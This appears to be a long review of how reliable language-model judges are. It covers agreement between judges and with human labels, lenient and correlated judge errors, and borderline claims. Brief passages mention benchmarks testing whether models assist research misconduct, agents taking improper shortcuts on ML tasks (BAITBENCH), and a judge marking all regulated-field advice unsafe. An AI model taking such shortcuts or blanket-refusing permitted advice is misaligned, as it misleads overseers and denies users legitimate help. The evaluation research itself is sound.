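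A single judge's stated confidence is of limited use for finding disputed claims, because 76 percent of all answers came with a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10. The lowest confidence among the five models was more informative. Where every model gave at least 9, only 3 percent of claims had verdicts two or more steps apart, compared with 54 percent where at least one model gave 6 or less. Finding the lowest confidence requires running all five models.

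The study has some weaknesses. Jordanov is the chief executive of Lenz, a fact-checking company that stands to benefit from a finding that no single model is dependable, although the researchers have published every verdict so that others can check the count. Claude Fable 5 gave no valid output for 145 claims, and Claude Opus 4.8 supplied nearly all of those verdicts, so one of the five judges is a combination of two models. Lenz also rewrote the claims to remove ambiguous wording, which probably reduced disagreement. Each model judged each claim only once, so some of the differences may be random variation.

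Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, studied models that keep searching when more searching cannot improve the answer. Three judges, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-4-Scout and Llama-4-Maverick, used reference answers to grade GPT-4o-mini's answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Pairs of judges agreed on 89.4 percent of these grades on average. For unanswerable questions, the judges decided only whether the model had declined to answer, and average agreement was 92.3 percent. When three judges split on a yes/no verdict, two of the three pairs disagree, so the judges must have split on about 11.6 percent of those responses.

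The 89.4 percent is well below the 98.2 percent that two other studies found for short answers. Weaker judges may be one reason. Another may be that Xie and colleagues' figure includes disagreements over whether the model had attempted an answer, whereas one of the other studies counted only replies that both judges treated as attempts. The three judges are also less independent than the paper suggests, because two are Llama 4 models and the third was grading its own answers.

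Whether 89.4 percent agreement is good enough depends on the size of the effect a researcher wants to measure. Search raised the tested models' average answer accuracy from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, and a change of judge is unlikely to reverse a difference that large. But Xie and colleagues also report that o4-mini's answer accuracy rose from 74.1 to 74.6 percent as it reasoned for longer. When judges disagree on about one answer in ten, a different judge could easily reverse a half-point difference.

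*MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark, compares judges from three developers: GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3. Each scored the same 200 samples for every measure. For factual correctness, alpha was 0.68 on answers to questions and 0.55 on summaries. Both tasks used the same judges and measure, so the drop must come from the task. Answers to questions are short and easy to check, while judges of a summary have to decide how much paraphrase and omission still counts as accurate.

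The same researchers ran GPT-4o Mini ten times on each sample, which the Lenz study did not do with its models. Scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of one judge, depending on the measure. If the Lenz models behave similarly, random variation explains only a small part of their disagreement, though their web searches may make their scores vary more between runs.

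The *MÖVE* judges disagreed partly because some were stricter than others. On faithfulness, which measures whether an answer stays within its source, GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest score of the three on 90 percent of samples, and it averaged 0.823, against 0.898 for Mistral. GPT-4o Mini required the source to state a causal link outright, while Llama accepted one that a reader could infer. But strictness doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because it alone would have left the judges' rankings of the samples much the same, and the correlations between those rankings were about as low as the alphas.

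### Two judges on other kinds of answers

Some of the largest two-judge comparisons cover subjects other than factual accuracy. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether 16 models would help with research misconduct, such as inventing missing results. Some prompts asked for misconduct openly, others disguised it, and a fifth of all prompts were legitimate requests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each of 21,600 responses complied or refused. Both returned usable verdicts on 20,548, and they agreed on 96.3 percent of these, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.942.

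Both figures slightly overstate agreement. GPT-5.5 failed to return a usable verdict on 0.5 percent of responses and Claude on 4.5 percent. Claude's failure rate was highest, at 7 percent, on the best-disguised requests. Agreement on the full set could be anywhere from 91.6 to 96.5 percent, depending on what the missing verdicts would have been.

The kappa of 0.942 is also higher than that for any of the five prompt types, which ranged from 0.820 to 0.937. The judges chose between one pair of labels for misconduct requests and another pair for legitimate ones. Treating these as four separate labels lowers the agreement expected by chance to about 36 percent, which reproduces the published figure. Merging them into "complied" and "refused" would give a kappa of about 0.92, which is still very high, and the judges clearly agree on what a refusal looks like.

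Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, asked nine models to respond to 200 moral dilemmas and then defend their reasoning against critical questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored the defences on criteria such as whether the reasons were sufficient. The researchers compared only whether each judge gave the lowest score, which counts as a failure. On this measure, the judges agreed on 99.1 percent of 72,587 individual scores.

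There were about 21 scores per defence. When the researchers grouped the scores by defence and counted a defence as disputed if the judges differed about failure on any criterion, agreement fell to 89.6 percent of 3,389 defences. The disputed scores tended to cluster in the same defences. If they had been spread randomly, about 18 percent of defences would have contained at least one, rather than 10.4 percent.

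The disagreements also clustered by model. The judges disagreed on none of the defences by Qwen 3.6 Plus and on fewer than 5 percent for six other models, but on 30 percent for Llama 3.3 and 29 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Llama often ignored the required answer format, so the judges were partly scoring garbled text. Claude was judging its own defences, but self-preference is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because GPT-5.4 failed those defences for not answering the questions adequately at almost the same rate as Claude did. A reader who saw only those two rates would have little reason to expect the judges to disagree so often.

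In a third study too, most of the judges' disagreement did not show up in the gap between their average scores. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight open models understand privacy when one piece of data, such as a group photo, concerns several people. The models answered nine questions about each of 97 scenarios, with every question phrased five ways, and Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B marked the answers. The models' average accuracy was 74.8 percent under the Llama judge and 73.8 percent under the Qwen judge, but the judges disagreed on 4.3 percent of the 34,920 answers.

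### Why agreement varies so much

The table below gives the main result of each comparison, along with two from a study of safety judgments.

| Study | Judges | Verdict | Average agreement between two judges | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordanov and colleagues | 5 | Five-point truth scale | 63.5% | alpha 0.77 |
| Xie and colleagues, answers | 3 | Correct, incorrect or not attempted | 89.4% | Not reported |
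| *MÖVE*, question answering | 3 | Factual correctness score | Not reported | alpha 0.68 |
| *MÖVE*, summaries | 3 | Factual correctness score | Not reported | alpha 0.55 |
| Meguimtsop and colleagues | 2 | Complied or refused | 96.3% | kappa 0.94 |
| Henselmans and colleagues, single scores | 2 | Failed or not | 99.1% | Not reported |
| Henselmans and colleagues, whole defences | 2 | Failed or not | 89.6% | Not reported |
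| Hussain and colleagues | 2 | Correct or incorrect | 95.7% | Not reported |
| *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, advice | 6 | Safe or not | 73.8% | alpha −0.04 |
| The same study, violence | 6 | Safe or not | 92.0% | alpha 0.60 |

The number of categories explains part of the difference between Lenz and the rest. A judge that calls a claim True and one that calls it Mostly True disagree on a five-point scale, but both would probably accept the claim if they could only accept or reject it. The Lenz headline figure of 63 percent also counts every claim on which at least one of the five judges disagrees with the others. Adding judges can raise that figure but cannot lower it, even if each pair agrees as often as before.

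Judges disagree more on harder questions, even when the judges and the scale stay the same. In the privacy benchmark, the two judges disagreed on one of 3,880 answers about who was sending the data, but on 13.4 percent of answers to the most open-ended question, which asked what the data would reveal about other people. The Lenz models gave verdicts two or more steps apart on 30 percent of health claims and 13 percent of history claims. Each group has fewer than 200 claims, so these two percentages are rough.

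The safety study shows how far raw agreement and alpha can diverge when one verdict is much more common than the other. Six judges answered yes/no questions about GPT-4o Mini's responses to 300 English requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and to 56 English requests involving violence and similar harms. When deciding whether a response was a refusal, the judges agreed 99.77 percent of the time on the advice requests and 95.47 percent on the violent ones. But alpha was much lower for the advice requests, at 0.40, than for the violent ones, at 0.90.

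GPT-4o Mini almost never refused to give advice, so the alpha of 0.40 depends on very few responses. Six judges form 15 pairs, which makes about 4,500 comparisons over 300 responses. The judges disagreed in 0.23 percent of these, or about ten, which could all come from two disputed responses. The low alpha therefore does not mean that these judges are bad at recognising refusals. The violent requests, which produced a real mixture of refusals and other responses, suggest that they are good at it.

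The safety verdicts are more worrying. On the advice requests, alpha was −0.04, even though raw agreement was 73.8 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the responses unsafe, while the other judges marked most of them safe. This pattern can produce high raw agreement. In an extreme case, where five judges approve every response and a sixth rejects every response, two-thirds of the pairs of judges agree on every item, even though no judge has distinguished safe responses from unsafe ones.

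The Lenz models agreed less often than these safety judges, at 63.5 percent, but had a far higher alpha. Their verdicts covered the whole scale and were usually close to one another, so they carry much more information about which claims are true. In *SciIntBench*, higher agreement likewise came with a lower kappa. The judges agreed on 99.0 percent of responses to legitimate requests, with a kappa of 0.820, and on 92.4 percent of responses to one type of disguised request, with a kappa of 0.846.

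The 99.1 percent agreement on the moral defences calls for the same caution because failures were rare. The judges recorded failures in only 18 percent of even the whole defences. If each judge failed about that share of them, the 89.6 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.65.

### How far a score depends on the judge

Comparing judges shows how much a result would change if a developer switched judges. On the privacy benchmark, the choice of judge changes which model ranks first. Under the Qwen judge, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B tie for first with 82.5 percent, and Llama-3.1-70B comes third with 82.3 percent. Under the Llama judge, Llama-3.1-70B leads with 83.9 percent and Qwen2.5-72B falls to fourth.

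There is only thin evidence that each judge favors its own family, although each ranks a model from that family first. The Llama judge scored all eight models higher than the other judge did, by an average of 1.2 points for the two Llama models and about 1 point for the six Qwen models. The leading models' scores were close enough that small differences in leniency could change their order.

Comparing two judges can also show that they treat a model family differently, but not which of them is biased. In *SciIntBench*, the refusal rate for OpenAI's models was about one percentage point higher when GPT-5.5 judged the answers than when Claude did. For Anthropic's models, it was only 0.1 points higher. Refusing is the right response to a misconduct request, so the larger gap for OpenAI's models could equally mean that GPT-5.5 is slightly generous to them or that Claude is slightly harsh on them.

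The Lenz verdicts also imply a minimum error rate. If each claim has exactly one right label, at least 23 percent of the five models' verdicts were wrong, even if the most common verdict was right every time. Jordanov and colleagues make a similar argument but acknowledge that some claims may reasonably fit more than one label. The minimum is much lower if a verdict one step from the right one is acceptable, because then a mistake is certain only for the 109 claims with verdicts three or four steps apart.

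The privacy benchmark reports a "both wrong" rate of up to 41 percent for some questions. This seems to be the share of answers that both judges marked wrong, so it measures the tested models' mistakes, not how often both judges were mistaken.

The judge that disagrees most with the others may not be the worst. Sonar matched a majority of the other four Lenz models only 63 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for Claude. But Sonar Deep Research is designed for multi-step research, and it used the middle verdicts more than any other model. It may have found caveats that the others missed, or it may have qualified claims that were simply true. In the safety study, Haiku's explanation for its verdicts was that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields at all. A developer with that policy would want Haiku as its judge, even though the other five usually outvoted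 it.

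## Studies that check judges against human labels

Comparing two judges cannot reveal the errors they share, so researchers also compare judges with people. In several studies, judges agreed with each other much more than they agreed with people. The human labels also contain errors, which can make a judge look more or less accurate than it is.

### Two small judges that both scored too high

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people and two small open-weight models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score the same 300 responses from 0 to 100. The responses came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which answered each of 100 questions three times. The questions covered factual knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Each model judge scored every response three times with the same rubric and without a reference answer.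 Tiwari then compared each judge's average score for a response with the average of the nine human scores.

The two judges, LLaMA and Qwen, differed by 16.86 points on average. LLaMA differed from the human average by 27.71 points and Qwen by 18.64, so each judge was closer to the other than to the human average. Without the human scores, one could infer only that the judges' average error was at least 8.4 points, half the difference between them. Measured against the human scores, it was 23.2 points.

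Shared error accounts for the difference. The identity that links two judges' errors to their disagreement also works on a numerical scale:

27.71 + 18.64 ≈ 16.86 + 2 × 14.75

The error that both judges made in the same direction averaged 14.75 points in size and was mostly upward. On average, LLaMA scored the responses 23.04 points higher than people did, and Qwen scored them 9.54 points higher. Averaging the two judges' scores would still have left them about 16 points too high.

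Running the judges again would not have exposed the problem. LLaMA, the less accurate judge, gave the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of responses, compared with 92.3 percent for Qwen. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had a judge read transcripts of 2,160 conversations from tau2-bench, a test of AI agents that handle airline and retail requests. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2 percent of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which checks the database's final state, on only 56.2 percent of conversations.

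The errors Tiwari measured would probably differ in size with stronger judges or on other tasks. The two models' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.28 and 0.34 in Tiwari's study, but at 0.78 and 0.67 in Judge's Verdict, a benchmark in which judges compare an answer with a reference answer. The reference answer probably explains much of the improvement. The order of the two judges also reversed, so a judge that does better on one task may do worse on another.

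Tiwari's human scores are also unusual because the average correlation between pairs of the nine raters was 0.967, which is very high for people scoring independently on a 100-point scale. The paper does not describe how the raters were recruited or trained.

### Comparing 54 judges with the human range

Han and colleagues built Judge's Verdict from 1,994 answers to questions from six datasets, including Wikipedia questions, technical support and company documents. Three trained annotators gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it matched the reference answer. The researchers then had 54 models score the same answers and put each model through two tests.

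Thirty-six models passed the first test, which required a correlation of at least 0.80 between a model's scores and the average human scores. Correlation measures whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a judge can pass even if it consistently scores too high. For example, if people give 0 to 40 answers, 0.5 to another 40 and 1 to the remaining 20, a judge that raises every 0 to 0.5 and every 0.5 to 1 still has a correlation of 0.87 with them. But its accuracy score is 80 percent, compared with 40 percent from people, and it matches their scores on only 20 of the 100 answers, for a kappa of −0.11.

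Real judges can differ in this way too. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) compared Qwen and Gemini judges on 2,070 records of AI agents at work. On one measure, scored from 0 to 1, the correlation between the judges was 0.918, but Gemini's average was 0.597 and Qwen's was 0.427. The average absolute difference between their scores was 0.170, the same as the gap between the averages, so Gemini almost never gave the lower score.

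The second test in Judge's Verdict therefore uses kappa. Han and colleagues calculated each model's average kappa with the three annotators and compared it with the annotators' kappa with one another, which averaged 0.801. They expressed the difference as a z-score:

z = (model's kappa − average human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

They called a model "human-like" if z was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it was above 1.

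| Result | Models | Correlation | Kappa | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-consistent | 4 | 0.872–0.880 | 0.804–0.813 | Mixtral-8x22B, Llama 3 70B |
| Human-like | 23 | 0.826–0.874 | 0.753–0.806 | GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Passed on correlation, failed on kappa | 9 | 0.800–0.823 | 0.709–0.754 | GPT-4o, GPT-5-chat |
| Failed on correlation | 18 | Below 0.80 | 0.724 or lower | GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen2.5-7B |

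Half of the models passed both tests. Model size predicted scores poorly, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored above the human range while Llama 3.1 405B scored within it.

The argument for checking kappa is sound, but these results don't show that the check is needed. Each of the nine models that failed the second test had a lower correlation than any of the 27 that passed, so raising the correlation threshold from 0.80 to 0.825 would have selected the same models. The generous judge in the example has a very high correlation and a poor kappa, but none of the 54 judges had both.

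The limits of the human range are also unreliable. Three annotators form only three pairs, so the standard deviation comes from three numbers. The researchers recalculated the human figures for each model's group, so Qwen2.5-32B passed with a kappa of 0.753 while Mixtral-8x7B failed with 0.754. The four "super-consistent" models beat the human average by at most 0.012. If the lower limit for z were −1.96, 33 of the 36 models would pass.

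### A stronger judge that gives too much credit

Stronger judges can be too generous as well. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that answers university students' questions about postponing exams. Three people and a GPT-5.4 judge scored its answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2 for correctness and for groundedness, or whether the policy documents supported the answer. For correctness, people gave an average of 1.24 and the judge 1.44, equivalent to accuracy scores of 62 and 72 percent. The average groundedness scores were closer, at 1.63 for people and 1.67 for the judge.

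The judge's correctness score matched the median human score for only 18 of the 43 answers, and kappa was 0.144. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the match rate is wide, from about 28 to 57 percent. All three human raters gave the same correctness score to only 24 answers, which suggests the task was difficult for people too.

The researchers also scored a second version of the chatbot, which used the same small Llama model at full numerical precision instead of a compressed copy. The judge now matched people on 30 of the 43 answers, and kappa for correctness rose to 0.463. Farinas and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people more when the answers are better. A judge that errs mainly by being lenient would show this pattern, because better answers contain fewer mistakes for it to miss. Zhu's judge would show it too, since nearly all its errors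 were lenient.

A lenient judge also understates the difference between a weak model and a better one. The average correctness score people gave rose by 0.19 points from the first version to the second, while the judge's average rose by much less. A university that relied on the judge could conclude that compressing the model had reduced its accuracy only slightly. The two versions also ran on different services and used different code to retrieve documents, so compression may not fully explain the rise in people's scores.

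On the second version, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B agreed with one another about correctness slightly more than the three people did, with an alpha of 0.71 compared with 0.64. Yet GPT-5.4's kappa with the human scores was only 0.46. Alpha and kappa are calculated differently, so the size of the gap between 0.71 and 0.46 means little, but someone who looked only at agreement among the judges would not have seen that GPT-5.4 scored differently from people.

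### How often judges make the same mistakes

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured how strongly a model's errors correlate across repeated runs when it judges the same items. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges, this correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models.

Majority voting could therefore correct very little. Qwen3-1.7B chose the better answer 46.3 percent of the time with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five. The total gain of 1.9 points amounts to about eight pairs.

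Qwen3-32B, a more accurate judge, was right on 67.8 percent of the pairs. If its errors were independent from run to run, a majority of five votes would be right about 81 percent of the time. With an error correlation of 0.95, the formula that Yang and colleagues use gives 68 percent, which is practically no gain. Two runs with that correlation would disagree on only about 2 percent of pairs and both be wrong on about 31 percent, so comparing them would reveal hardly any of the errors.

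Repeated runs of one model are the least independent kind of jury, but juries of different models also did worse than independent errors would predict. Hossain and colleagues found that errors coincided even more among the accurate leading models they tested, including models from different developers, than in their main group of ten judges. Treating judges' errors as independent can change a study's conclusion as well as its margin of error. In up to 28 percent of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because of this assumption.

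*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured how often judges repeated another judge's errors. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, a judge called Jev Noul gave 92 verdicts that conflicted with the human labels. Three language-model judges repeated those verdicts 55.8 percent of the time, about twice the 27.5 percent expected if the errors were unrelated. Adding one of the three as a second judge would therefore have exposed, on average, fewer than half of Jev Noul's errors.

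*BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take improper shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as judges. The two agreed on 93.6 percent of runs. The researchers then collected 31 human labels, mostly on difficult cases. On the 25 cases where everyone gave a clear verdict, each judge matched the human label 19 times (76 percent). The judges agreed with each other on 23 of those cases, and their shared verdict matched the human label 18 times (78 percent). The sample is too small, and too deliberately weighted toward difficult cases, to estimate the judges' usual error rate. But on these cases, where a developer would most want a second judge's help, agreement between the judges barely raised the chance that their verdict was right.

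### The limits of human labels

These studies count a judge as wrong when it differs from a human label, but the label may be wrong. When several judges reject the same label, the judges may share an error or the person may have made a mistake. The only way to tell is to recheck the claim against its evidence.

In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts often disagreed about whether answers stated particular scientific claims. Kappa between two experts averaged 0.48, while kappa between an expert and a model judge averaged 0.59 for one judge and 0.55 for another. Agreement among the experts varied by subject, from an alpha of 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology, although the immunology figure comes from only 16 claims. Expert agreement fell below the minimum levels the researchers had set in advance, so they declined to say whether either judge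 was good enough.

A judge can agree with experts more than they agree with each other because it makes fewer mistakes. If two experts are each right on 90 percent of yes/no verdicts and their errors are independent, they agree with each other 82 percent of the time, while a perfect judge would agree with each of them 90 percent of the time. But a judge that makes the same mistakes as people could also show high agreement with them. Han and colleagues leave open whether their four "super-consistent" judges are more reliable than people or miss distinctions that people notice.

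A judge can also match the average level of human agreement yet fail on easy items. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), people and a model judge used four labels to classify what happened to a model's claim after a user disputed it. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a person and 0.54 between two people, so the judge seemed about as good as another person. Yet when both people chose the same label, the judge chose it only 44.9 percent of the time. That figure rose to 85.2 percent when the labels were reduced to whether the model kept or dropped its claim, so the judge differed from people mainly on the finer distinctions.

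People can also agree and still be wrong. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) asked two annotators whether pairs of records described the same thing, a question with a known answer. Like many model judges, they were too willing to accept, recognising every true match but only 82.7 percent of the non-matches. Their overall accuracy was 91.3 percent.

Even a small human error rate can badly distort a judge's apparent error rates when most claims are true. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 claims are true, and that people mislabel 5 percent of the true claims and 5 percent of the false ones. They will label 140 claims false, of which 95 are false and 45 are true. A perfect judge accepts those 45 true claims, so it would appear to accept 32 percent of false claims when measured against the human labels.

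Human errors of this kind could explain some of the leniency that studies find in judges. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct a judge's estimated error rates if the human error rates are known. The correction assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the human errors, both among true claims and among false ones. If the judge and the people tend to accept the same plausible but false claims, the judge will still look more accurate than it is.

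Human labels are expensive, so studies often have too few items labelled by two people. *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of texts about car features, reports a kappa of 0.682 between a model and people and 0.641 between people. The model labelled all 1,301 tasks, but only 108 of them had labels from two people. If those 108 tasks were harder than the rest, the comparison would make the model look better than it should. Calculating the model's agreement with people on the same 108 tasks would be fairer.

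*AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test for datasets in which different people labelled different items. It compares agreement in panels that include the model with agreement in all-human panels. The researchers recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a model whose labels carry no information can pass when human agreement is very low. No test based on agreement with people can detect a mistake that the model and the people share.

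A small sample also leaves a wide margin of error. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises collecting at least 30 human labels for each condition, on randomly chosen items that the developer did not use to refine the judge's prompt. If a judge is wrong on three of 30 items, the 95 percent confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 3 to 26 percent, which is narrow enough to rule out a terrible judge but too wide to choose between two good ones. Chance-corrected measures can be even less stable. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) warns that, with 100 texts and few positive labels, changing a single label can dramatically shift alpha, one such measure.

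Researchers can learn more from a small number of human labels by choosing the items carefully. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a judge marked about 79 percent of the facts in meeting summaries as supported, so a person who answered "supported" every time would have agreed with it on about 79 percent of a random sample. The researchers therefore aimed for an even split between facts the judge had accepted and facts it had rejected, which would have lowered that person's agreement to about 50 percent. An even split gives people more rejected facts to check, but the resulting agreement rate does not apply to the full set of summaries. To estimate agreement on the full set, researchers have to weight the accepted and rejected facts by their original shares.

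## Experiments on borderline claims

When two judges disagree, rechecking the claim against its evidence often shows that one of them made a mistake. A borderline claim is harder to settle because its verdict changes with the judge, the run or which reasonable reading of the grading rule is used. Researchers have isolated several causes and shown how much these claims can change an accuracy score even when the tested model's answers stay the same.

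### Rounding and missing evidence

If a table gives a country's unemployment rate as 12.46 percent and a model writes 12.5 percent, most readers would accept the claim, but a judge that checks every figure exactly would reject it. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* shows how often judges disagree on such claims. Its two judges, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, checked 103,880 claims about OECD statistics against the data behind each claim.

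| | Llama: true | Llama: false | Llama: not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3: true | 87,517 | 579 | 4,695 |
| Qwen3: false | 4,679 | 441 | 339 |
| Qwen3: not enough information | 1,683 | 33 | 3,914 |

Both judges marked 84 percent of the claims true, and at least one judge gave a different verdict on the other 16 percent. Qwen3 marked 5,459 claims false, mostly over minor rounding, and Llama accepted 86 percent of those. But rounding probably explains only about a third of the 16 percent. On 65 percent of the claims in that 16 percent, at least one judge answered that it did not have enough information.

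Claims that a figure had risen or fallen for at least eight years running fared worst, with only 75 percent receiving two "true" verdicts. The researchers traced most of the failures they examined to the data the judges received. The procedure for writing these claims selected only the first and last year of each run, and two values cannot show that a figure rose or fell every year in between.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested the effect of missing evidence by giving the same judge an answer with and without its source. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that it could not estimate the cost from them. Given only this reply, the judge did not flag it in any of three runs. When also given the passages, the judge flagged the reply because one passage gave a price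 per square foot.

Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of giving judges the source using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it does not flag. Guessing gives 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest one did not make up for a missing source.

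Judges given only the most relevant 11 percent of the source kept 98 percent of their ability to find errors. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors they found by 2 to 5 percentage points. Two judges that run their own searches can therefore disagree about a claim because one found the right paragraph and the other did not.

### Outdated facts, partial answers and hedges

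Judges can also have evidence from different dates. SelfAware, a set of questions from 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country, so a judge that relies on its reference answer rejects "India", while a judge that searches the web accepts it. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared the reference answers to time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks with answers from the web in July 2025. Between 24 and 64 percent of those reference answers no longer matched. On 17 to 24 percent of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer and the old reference contradicted it.

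The 64 percent for BoolQ looks too high, because its questions are yes-or-no and random answers would contradict only half of the reference answers. Something probably went wrong in the search or the matching. Human reviewers found that about 90 percent of a sample of the web answers reflected the evidence correctly, so some of the mismatches in the other benchmarks are probably false alarms too.

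An outdated passage can create the same dispute. Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched BoolQ's reference answers when the model was not given the accompanying passages, and 12.2 points less often when it was. An answer that follows an outdated passage is faithful to its source but wrong about current facts, so the verdict depends on whether the judge is supposed to check the answer against the passage or against current facts.

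Partly correct answers are hard to score when they contain more than the question asked for. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) includes a question about whether UNESCO currently lists Cheoyongmu, a Korean court dance, as "inscribed" or "proclaimed". The correct answer is "inscribed", with a date of November 2009. A model that replies "inscribed" but gives December 2011 answers the question correctly and adds a false date. A judge that compares only the answer with the reference accepts this reply, a judge that checks every detail rejects it, and a judge that can give a middle grade may call it partly correct. Splitting the reply into two claims removes most of the difficulty, because one is true and the other is false.

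Splitting does not help with hedges. "The bridge probably opened in 1932" is a single claim, and if the bridge did open that year, a judge has to decide whether "probably" should lower the score. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that model judges marked answers down for such wording, while people barely did. In a sample of 100 questions, human graders put accuracy at 87.3 percent for plain answers and 87.0 percent for hedged ones. The judges were models from 2024 or earlier, so the bias may be larger or smaller now. Hedged claims that are false are even harder to grade. If the bridge opened in 1932, "it may have opened in 1931" gives the wrong year but makes no firm claim.

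### Errors that an answer reports without endorsing

An answer can also contain a false statement without asserting it. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) examined teams of three AI agents that planned a trip together. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. In some trials the agents exchanged no messages, and in others each agent read everything the others wrote. The original judge, GPT-4o-mini, received six facts about the trip and flagged every fact that an agent's output contradicted.

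The original judge would count a sentence as a hallucination even if it pointed out an error. For example, it would flag a planner's note that the booking record lists Lisbon while the task calls for Barcelona. The judge flagged far more facts when the agents could read each other's work, and Rodrigues first took this as evidence that the error was spreading through the team, but some of those flags could have come from agents catching it.

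Rodrigues then had three judges from different developers label each fact again, separating wrong values that an agent asserted from those it attributed to someone else. The table gives the average share of facts that received each label.

| | No messages | Agents read everything | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge: any contradiction | 28.9% | 55.4% | +26.5 points |
| New judges: wrong value asserted or attributed | 27.3% | 47.3% | +20.0 points |
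| New judges: wrong value attributed to someone else | 14.8% | 36.9% | +22.0 points |
| New judges: wrong value asserted | 12.5% | 10.4% | −2.1 points |

The new judges reproduced most of the original increase when they counted every mention, but found no increase when they counted only assertions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the last row runs from −4.6 to +0.4 points, so the data do not establish a decrease either. In the trials with full sharing, the planner and the third agent, an advisor, wrote 50 of the outputs. By majority vote, the judges found that none of these 50 asserted the wrong city and that 49 attributed it to another agent or source.

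Rodrigues withdrew the claim, first made in a June 2026 preprint, that the error had spread. The preprint's outputs no longer exist, so the new figures come from a later version of the experiment. They rest on only ten trials with full sharing, and no person has yet checked the new labels. The task prompt asked agents to point out conflicts, which makes this kind of reporting more likely. A single model answering a single question has fewer occasions to quote someone else's mistake, although it does so when it corrects a common misconception.

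### When the run, the scale or the prompt changes

A judge's verdict on the same claim and evidence can vary randomly between identical runs. Two judges can also differ in a stable way, for example when one always rejects rounded figures and the other always accepts them.

Random variation mostly cancels out in a large test. Suppose a judge decided 16 of 200 claims by coin flip. The accuracy score it gave would typically differ from its average by about 1 percentage point. With 160 such claims out of 2,000, the difference would be about 0.3 points. But a judge that always rejected those claims would give a score 8 points lower than one that always accepted them, however large the test.

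*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured random variation on a factual task. Three open-weight judges each ran three times with the same prompt and settings, labelling summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source articles. Each judge was compared only with itself, yet agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B.

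Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised balanced accuracy against human labels by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also warn that switching off random sampling makes judges less accurate, but the evidence is thin. Accuracy without sampling was 0.2 to 0.7 points below the average sampled run, no more than the standard deviation between runs.

Random variation is much greater on some items than on others. In the study by Yagubyan, 14 of the 29 questions were easy for the judges, and only 2.9 percent of verdicts on them differed from the majority, compared with 23.6 percent on the 15 hard questions. Over all the questions, a majority vote of 11 runs matched the 50-run majority 95 percent of the time, but for the hard questions even 50 runs were not enough to reach that level.

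Some of this variation may not be random. Yagubyan describes the runs as repeats of the same comparison, but the protocol also changes the order of the two responses from run to run. A judge with position bias would look inconsistent even if it always gave the same verdict for the same order.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) measured run-to-run variation and the effect of answer order separately. Four small models each compared 100 pairs of answers. Repeating the comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 verdicts per judge. Repeated runs alone would have made these judges look perfectly reliable.

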